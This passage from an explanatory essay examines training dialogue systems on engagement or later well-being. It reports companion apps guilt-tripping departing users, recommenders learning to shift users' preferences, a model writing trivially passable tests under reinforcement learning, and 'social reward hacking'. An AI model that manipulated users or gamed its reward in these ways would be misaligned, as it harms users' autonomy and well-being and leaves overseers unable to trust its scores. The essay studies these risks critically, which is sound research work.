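| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that rewarded continuation lengthened conversations the most but brought back the fewest users. Conversation length is therefore an unreliable predictor even of return visits. Avoiding requests for a different reply, which are clear complaints, did more to bring users back than prolonging the conversation. Factors unrelated to a reply's meaning also affect engagement. For instance, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

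*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern among users of Zo, an earlier chatbot. Those with the longest sessions had fewer sessions in total, though this is only a correlation.

Return visits aren't a measure of well-being either, since someone may come back because the last conversation settled nothing.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) shows how easily a system can raise engagement by pressuring users who say goodbye. The researchers sent goodbye messages to six companion apps. Five answered with emotional pressure 37% of the time on average, by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

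In a later experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and chose a goodbye message. The experiment randomised only the chatbot's next reply. After a plain farewell, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for another 16 seconds, compared with 3.60 messages and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

The effect on messages was 1.31 standard deviations, large enough to detect with about ten people per group. This helps explain why engagement is a tempting signal. One reply can visibly change engagement within a minute, whereas detecting the same reply's effect on well-being might take hundreds of thousands of people.

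Curiosity explained why people kept writing after a reply that hinted at something more to say, and anger partly explained the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 75% of a sample of 250 conversations where people kept writing, they repeated that they wanted to leave. A system that treated each extra message as a sign of interest would have counted messages such as "You can't stop me" as successes, even though the person was objecting.

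Asking users whether they intend to quit wouldn't catch every such tactic. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Ratings averaged 46 out of 100 after a plain farewell and 74 after the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm. The promise of "one more thing" increased engagement the most, yet ratings after it averaged 43, not significantly different from the plain farewell. But the participants were imagining themselves as users, and might feel differently after hearing the same line every night for a month.

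### Emotion classifiers and survey answers

OpenAI has tried to detect emotional use from the text of conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad questions cover loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If one of these applies, the program then runs related, more specific questions, such as whether the user seeks support or the system calls them "honey". The researchers ran the classifiers on more than three million conversations without anyone reading the text.

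They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users. Users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations with signs of loneliness, dependence, affection or a search for support. This is better evidence than agreement between two language models, because the users answered for themselves. But their answers described how they saw ChatGPT at about the same time, not how they were doing later, and users who answered a pop-up survey may not be typical.

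The classifiers are most useful for finding people whom an average would hide. Most users almost never triggered them, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months. Signs of emotional use stayed level or declined for most of them but increased for a minority. A developer could contact these users, with their consent, and ask how they are. The classifiers don't show whether someone's emotional use comes from the system's influence or from something else in their life, such as a divorce.

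Classifier scores are harder to use as a reward. About a third of the specific classifiers score the system's messages, so a developer could lower those scores by forbidding the system to use pet names. In the 28-day trial with MIT, the more engaging voice triggered these classifiers more often than the neutral voice did, but users' own messages did not show the same pattern.

The same research also shows why correlations from ordinary use can mislead. On the platform, most classifiers triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, the system's messages showed more emotional cues in text. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because the tasks and users also differed, but much of the gap on the platform may reflect who chooses to speak and what they want to talk about.

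### Grading replies against rules

Developers can also check whether a system follows rules that experts believe protect users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such a test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. A language model grades whether replies break OpenAI's rules. On these test cases, the share of replies that didn't break them rose from 50.7% for the version of 15 August 2025 to 97.6% for the version of 3 October.

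OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The low starting score partly reflects that selection, so it doesn't measure how many users had been receiving harmful replies. The improvement shows that OpenAI changed the model's behaviour a great deal in the situations it targeted.

For the score to serve as a surrogate, the rules must also be right about how people respond. Suppose a rule requires the system to mention friends and family whenever a user calls it their only friend. Some users may then call their sister, while others may feel dismissed and stop saying how lonely they are. The grader would give both conversations the same score. OpenAI could test this by randomly assigning users to one of two acceptable ways of following the rule and asking them about dependence and loneliness a month later.

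Graders usually see one conversation at a time, which hides problems that build up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to another. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and the system keeps them for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how often the model still failed.

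The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the added caution didn't make everyday conversations worse, and that its benefit would not have shown up in preference ratings.

A similar note could record that a user has asked for reassurance about the same partner on seven evenings, so that a grader could penalise the seventh reassurance even if the first was fine. But this would require a lasting record of someone's private worries in cases far less serious than those OpenAI's summaries cover, and an inaccurate note could distort many later conversations.

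### Three tiers of signal

Anderson and colleagues consider a user like the one in the example, who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. They propose three tiers of training signal, ordered by cost.

The easiest signals to measure are markers in a single reply that psychological theory links to well-being. A grader might check whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty instead of settling the matter too soon, invites them to consider another person's perspective, and offers support without endorsing their account. Reply B, the question, would do well on the first check. But a model could learn to pass the second by adding "How might they see it?" to every reply, even when the user's partner hits them. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers still need to validate such markers against outcomes that matter.

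A developer could validate a marker without measuring the effect of each reply. They could train one version of a model to use the marker often and another to use it rarely, assign users to each for several weeks, and then compare well-being. If the difference were 0.19 standard deviations, about 435 people per group would be enough to detect it. The developer could then use the marker to score single replies, but would need to repeat the check once training had made the marker more common.

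The second tier is a model that reads part of a conversation and predicts how it will turn out. The change in its prediction after each reply can serve as a reward, which makes it easier to tell which replies contributed to the outcome. Someone still has to choose the outcome to predict, and Anderson and colleagues stress that reward shaping doesn't determine that choice. Such a model is close to a surrogate index with the transcript as its early signal, so it has the same weakness. It might learn that users who mention friends do well, then reward replies that get people to mention friends. Training it on conversations in which some replies were chosen at random would help separate the effect of a reply from that of the user's circumstances.

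The most expensive proposed tier compares whole conversations by later results such as regret. This avoids predictions, but the comparisons are noisy. If outcomes are normally distributed and one style is better by 0.19 standard deviations, the user who received that style will have the better outcome in only 55% of random pairs with one user from each style. With a difference of 0.01, the figure is 50.3%. A model can learn from labels that are barely better than a coin toss, but it needs very many of them.

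Given these drawbacks, it may be best to use the tiers together. A developer could collect later outcomes from a modest number of users, test whether the markers and the predictive model predict those outcomes well, and train mainly on whichever do.

### Which signals researchers have checked against later outcomes

Researchers have tested very few of these signals by changing the system, measuring the signal and then measuring a delayed outcome. Conversation length was tested this way at Chai, but the outcome was whether users came back. For well-being, the clearest test is the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmer models improved mood right after conversations but not emotional health after four weeks.

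Stated intentions have weaker support. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, they correlated with what people later said they had done.

There appears to be no comparable test for the sentiment of the next message, OpenAI's emotion classifiers or its scores for emotional reliance. In the MIT trial, the heaviest users reported more dependence and also triggered more classifiers. This correlation doesn't show that a change that lowers classifier scores would also lower dependence.

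Testing a signal properly takes more than one experiment, because the signal might predict the effect of one change by luck. According to Sigerson and colleagues, estimating an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. An index built from sentiment, return visits and two classifiers would need at least four, and preferably many more. The experiments should also test changes similar to those the developer plans to make, since an index that works for changes to notifications may fail for changes to rankings.

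Small experiments can also make a useless signal appear to predict later well-being. If one group happens to contain more cheerful people, both its early signal and its later well-being will be higher, even if the two versions of the system are identical. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy in which the developer randomly splits each experiment's users into two halves, then measures the effect on the signal in one half and on the outcome in the other. This prevents the same chance differences from influencing both measurements.

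## Whether later feelings should be a training target

Training a dialogue system to improve how users feel a month after a conversation might be a mistake, even if a developer could reliably measure every user's feelings. The system could make people feel better in ways they would have refused if asked.

### The case for an opt-in well-being mode

Anderson and colleagues argue that companies offering large language models should provide at least one opt-in mode that they optimise and evaluate for long-term well-being. They start from the claim that, in personal matters, what people want to hear often differs from what serves them best. The experiments on sycophancy support this, since people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair a conflict. Nobody has measured how often the two differ in ordinary use.

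Their next premise is that training on immediate preferences favours telling people what they want to hear, and that companies have little reason to correct this when they charge by use or try to retain users. The evidence that training has this effect is fairly good, although in many cases preference training reduces agreement with false beliefs.

They also say that current systems are failing people, citing the UK trial in which most users followed a chatbot's advice but were no better off than people who had talked about hobbies. The trial is weaker support than it seems, because it didn't test a model trained for well-being.

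Finally, they compare AI advisers with mentors, coaches and therapists, who earn trust by being willing to say unwelcome things. The comparison is a good argument for candour, but it doesn't settle how to train a system to be candid. Therapists learn candour from supervisors and professional standards, not by having their behaviour adjusted after every session to raise clients' scores on a questionnaire a month later. A therapist trained that way might find that clients who expect less report feeling better, and learn to lower their expectations.

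In the proposed mode, users would choose whether the system acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The system would briefly explain any disagreement, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. It would also watch for patterns such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, point them out and ask whether the user wanted a different role. Training would treat support, truthfulness and the user's control over decisions as separate targets, with explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

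### Objections to the mode

Some people think assistants should by default give users what they prefer in the moment, because an assistant that aims at long-term well-being would seem intrusive or moralising. Anderson and colleagues reply that an opt-in coaching mode would leave the default unchanged. Someone who only wants a spreadsheet formula would then not be coached, but many of the people who most need coaching may never turn it on because they would rather be reassured. In one experiment, participants tried three unlabelled chatbots, and more than half chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

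Another objection is that measuring well-being over months would produce unreliable data or require surveillance. The reply is that follow-ups could collect minimal data from volunteers, and that companies already optimise for unaudited substitutes such as engagement, which also affect people's lives. This is a fair criticism of engagement, but there are other options. For example, OpenAI trained a model to follow rules about emotional reliance without rewarding either engagement or later well-being. Unreliable data also matter less for evaluation than for training, as the earlier sample sizes show.

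The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Anderson and colleagues respond to it with choice, stated reasons and the right to overrule the system, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. These safeguards work well when the system disagrees openly, but not when users fail to notice its influence, because people don't overrule advice they have come to regard as their own opinion.

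Others would change the product around the model instead, for example by adding reminders to take a break. Such changes are quicker to make and easier to revise. Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval will keep working against such features. The GPT-4o episode fits their answer, since OpenAI first changed the model's instructions but then restored the previous version anyway. So there is a good case for changing the training, but a developer can do that by penalising flattery, without making users' later feelings the reward.

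### OpenAI's stated aims

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

For practical tasks, the two signs are compatible. Someone who gets a quick answer about lab results may well return with another question. But both signs can mislead in the case of the evasive partner. Seven short visits for reassurance look like success by both signs. A user who stops asking after reply B, the question, may seem to have found the product less useful. OpenAI could reduce this problem by counting returns about the same worry separately from other returns.

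The statement also contains a rule about conduct. If a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer, which OpenAI calls "guiding—not deciding". A reader can check a transcript against this rule immediately, and the system's score doesn't rise if users become easier to please. OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement whether it trains on return visits or how it would measure long-term usefulness.

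### The incentive to change the user

Rewarding a system for one reply at a time gives it no incentive to change the user in ways that affect later conversations. Including the user's later state in the reward creates that incentive, and the system is then rewarded for anything that improves the score, including changing the user's standards.

In an invented example, a user's satisfaction with a relationship equals what the relationship offers minus what the user expects. The relationship offers 40 points and the user expects 60, so satisfaction is −20. The system could help the couple talk and raise what the relationship offers to 50, which would bring satisfaction to −10. Or it could persuade the user to expect only 30, which would bring satisfaction to +10 without improving the relationship. The system could also raise a user's mood by encouraging them to avoid a sister whose calls upset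 them, even if the calls are about something they need to face.

Persuasion may be unpleasant at first, but over a long enough horizon higher later ratings outweigh that, as in the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues, who devised that example, proved a general result for a system that can permanently move a person from one of two possible sets of standards to the other. If the person's average rating after the change is higher than the best average the system could achieve without it, every best policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough.

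In simulations, recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for people, can learn to shift users' preferences. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) showed this with a standard algorithm. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that planned ahead with one that considered only the next choice. Planning ahead raised total engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but it pushed users towards one narrow set of preferences. Judged by the users' original preferences, the value of what they chose fell from 1.99 to −0.08.

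The researchers designed these simulated users so that their preferences could shift and some preferences brought the algorithm more reward than others. The results therefore show that an algorithm can exploit such an opportunity, but not how large the opportunity is with real people. Nor do they show that a system trained on later well-being would mostly manipulate its users, since helping someone is often the easiest way to make them feel better. But the score alone doesn't distinguish help from manipulation.

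Going back to rewards for single replies wouldn't remove the problem either. A system can flatter a rater within one reply, and Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but later loses the user's trust. A longer horizon would reveal that loss, so extending the horizon discourages some kinds of harmful influence, but it encourages others.

### Socioaffective alignment

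A system may influence users more when they feel close to it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, cite evidence that people are more willing to take advice from those they feel emotionally connected to. They define *socioaffective alignment* as making a system serve human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life influence each other. The relationship can change both what users want and how they judge what they get, so the target can change during training and use.

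They use the term *social reward hacking* for cases where a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, but harm the user's long-term well-being. The example of lowered expectations suggests that a long-term reward can create a similar problem if the measure of well-being depends on standards the system can change.

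The paper describes three dilemmas, each linked to a basic psychological need. Comfort now can conflict with later growth, which affects people's sense of competence. Helping people decide can undermine their autonomy. Company from an AI can relieve loneliness but weaken ties with other people, which affects relatedness. The list is useful for choosing what to measure, but it can't serve as a training objective by itself because it doesn't specify how much loneliness to accept in exchange for more competence.

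### What the target should count

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a life go well. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) groups their theories into four families. In hedonic theories, well-being consists of pleasure and life satisfaction, while in conative theories it consists of fulfilled desires, including informed desires about what to want. In objective list theories, some things, such as close relationships and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. In perfectionist theories, a good life consists of exercising human capacities and virtues well.

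Three hypothetical users show how much the choice matters. The first is a man whose mother died last month, and his sadness is fitting. The second is a woman whose partner belittles her. If she left, she would lose her home and most of her friends, so she would feel better for the next year if she stayed. The third is a man who wanted to make up with an old friend but, after months of conversations with the system, now thinks friends are a burden. He is content and approves of the change.

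| Target | Grieving man | Woman with a belittling partner | Man who gave up on friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Favours distraction | Favours staying | Approves |
| Life satisfaction | Allows for sadness in a good life | Favours staying if she expects little | Approves, by his new standards |
| Autonomy | Lets him grieve in his own way | Favours an informed choice | Objects if the system steered him |
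| Functioning | Favours a quick return to routine | Could favour either choice | Objects to the loss of contact |

Pleasure is the worst target when a user is grieving for his mother. Comparing his pleasure with that of other bereaved people would avoid penalising the system for her death, but would still reward it for changing the subject. Life satisfaction is a better target because people can be sad and still judge that their lives are going well. However, they judge by their own standards, which the system can lower.

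Measures of functioning, such as sleep, work and time with other people, are harder to improve just by changing someone's mind. But they also depend on assumptions about how people should live. A man who cries every evening for six months and misses some work may be grieving as he wants to, and the woman's sleep and finances might get worse for a year after a decision she never regrets.

Autonomy concerns how someone reached a decision, which a questionnaire about the result may not reveal. The man who gave up on friends would probably say he made up his own mind. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes in preferences are hard to separate from undue influence. Autonomy may therefore work better as a limit on the system's methods than as a score to maximise, since a system could raise the score by assuring people that every choice was their own.

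Laukkonen and colleagues don't choose among the theories, because they think the different goods support one another. They want users and communities to decide what the system should aim for. This is reasonable for setting a product's aims, but a developer who combines several measures into one reward still has to weight them. In the woman's case, a small change in the weights could reverse the advice.

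### Prior endorsement

One proposed limit is to let the system change users only in ways they have endorsed beforehand. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish between guidance that users have authorised to align their actions with their deeper goals and goals that someone else sets for them. A record of what users originally wanted would be useful in the case of the man who gave up on friends, because it would show that he had asked for help with a reconciliation.

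But people can't always foresee what they will want. The man whose mother is still alive doesn't know how he will wish to grieve. Holding people to their earlier wishes can also trap them, as when the therapy chatbot described earlier keeps encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking. Carroll and colleagues add the case of Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

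Consent to particular methods is more informative than consent to a general aim such as "improve my well-being". The woman might allow the system to question her account of her partner but not to tell her whether to leave. A developer could check transcripts for violations of these terms without waiting to see how she felt.

### A baseline of no influence

Another proposal is to compare how users develop with the system to how they would have developed without it. The user's state before the first conversation is the simplest baseline, but a poor one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people change without being manipulated and that many changes are good for them. The grieving man will probably feel different in a year whatever the system does.

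A forecast of how the user would have changed without the system is a better baseline, but it is hard to define because he might have phoned his brother, used another chatbot or talked to nobody. If the system isn't allowed to move him away from that forecast at all, it also can't help him do better than he would have done without it.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a more selective method. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. During training, they calculate the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action. The system may still affect that part by accident, but it gets no extra reward for doing so.

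This could work for a recommender that earns money from clicks, but in emotional support the user's mood is delicate and is also what the developer wants to improve. If training ignored every effect on mood, the system would have nothing to learn from. A developer might instead protect only the user's standards, and reward the improvement in mood that the user would have reported by their old standards. That requires a causal model of the user, because experiments generally can't identify such effects beyond a single step.

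### Penalties for induced change

The 2022 recommender study tested a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The researchers rewarded both engagement and choices that users would also have valued under their original preferences, or under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows the results for the recommender that planned ahead.

| How the researchers valued what users chose | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
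|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Engagement fell by about 30% and the other two values rose sharply. The penalised system was bound to score well on the total, because it had been trained to maximise it. The method also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a user model learned from past behaviour, raising the total from 3.36 to 15.52. However, the learned model estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, more than twice its true value, so it identified the worse system but understated the harm.

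The researchers warn against a system that actively keeps preferences fixed. That risk is greater in emotional support, where people often want to change. A penalty on all change would discourage the system from consoling the grieving man or helping the woman expect better treatment. A penalty on harmful change would avoid this, but someone would first have to decide which changes are harmful.

### Rewarding forecasts instead of outcomes

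Developers could also reward a reply for its expected benefit, without using the outcome. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an overseer scores each step partly by how useful it seems for the future, and training optimizes each step only for its own score. A plan to lower someone's expectations over several weeks then gets no extra reward when it succeeds.

In one of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With the new method, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on independent ones.

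For emotional support, the overseer could be a panel of counsellors who judge whether a question is likely to help. The system wouldn't learn anything useful that the counsellors failed to foresee, and it could still flatter them within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't solve sycophancy. They also found that multi-step manipulation can return if the overseer's approval depends on observed outcomes, which is a reason to be cautious about a predictive model that a developer keeps retraining on the results of the system's own conversations.

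### Using later outcomes only for evaluation

The most cautious proposal is to measure later feelings but keep them out of training. This weakens the incentive to change users but does not remove it, because developers still use the results to decide which version to keep.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed the problem in a simple game. A program that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained one point in the next round. The programs were meant to maximize only their current round's score, so they should not have cooperated, and with ordinary training they almost never did. The researchers then trained many programs at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of these programs learned to cooperate. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made users' interests shift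 faster and further.

A system can raise its later ratings by lowering users' expectations, and how much this matters depends on how strongly the developer selects for those ratings. Suppose versions of a system differ at random in how much they do this, and their ratings differ for no other reason. On average, the better-rated of two versions will be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for this fault, and the best-rated of a hundred will be 2.5 above it. If the developer instead rejects only the worst-rated tenth and chooses among the rest on other grounds, the chosen version will on average be only about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean.

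Users' later feelings are therefore safer as a reason to reject a version of the system than as a score to maximise. But a version that had taught users to expect less would still pass. To catch it, the developer would also need evidence that doesn't depend on users' current standards, such as what they originally asked for, whether they still see their friends, and what the system said to them.
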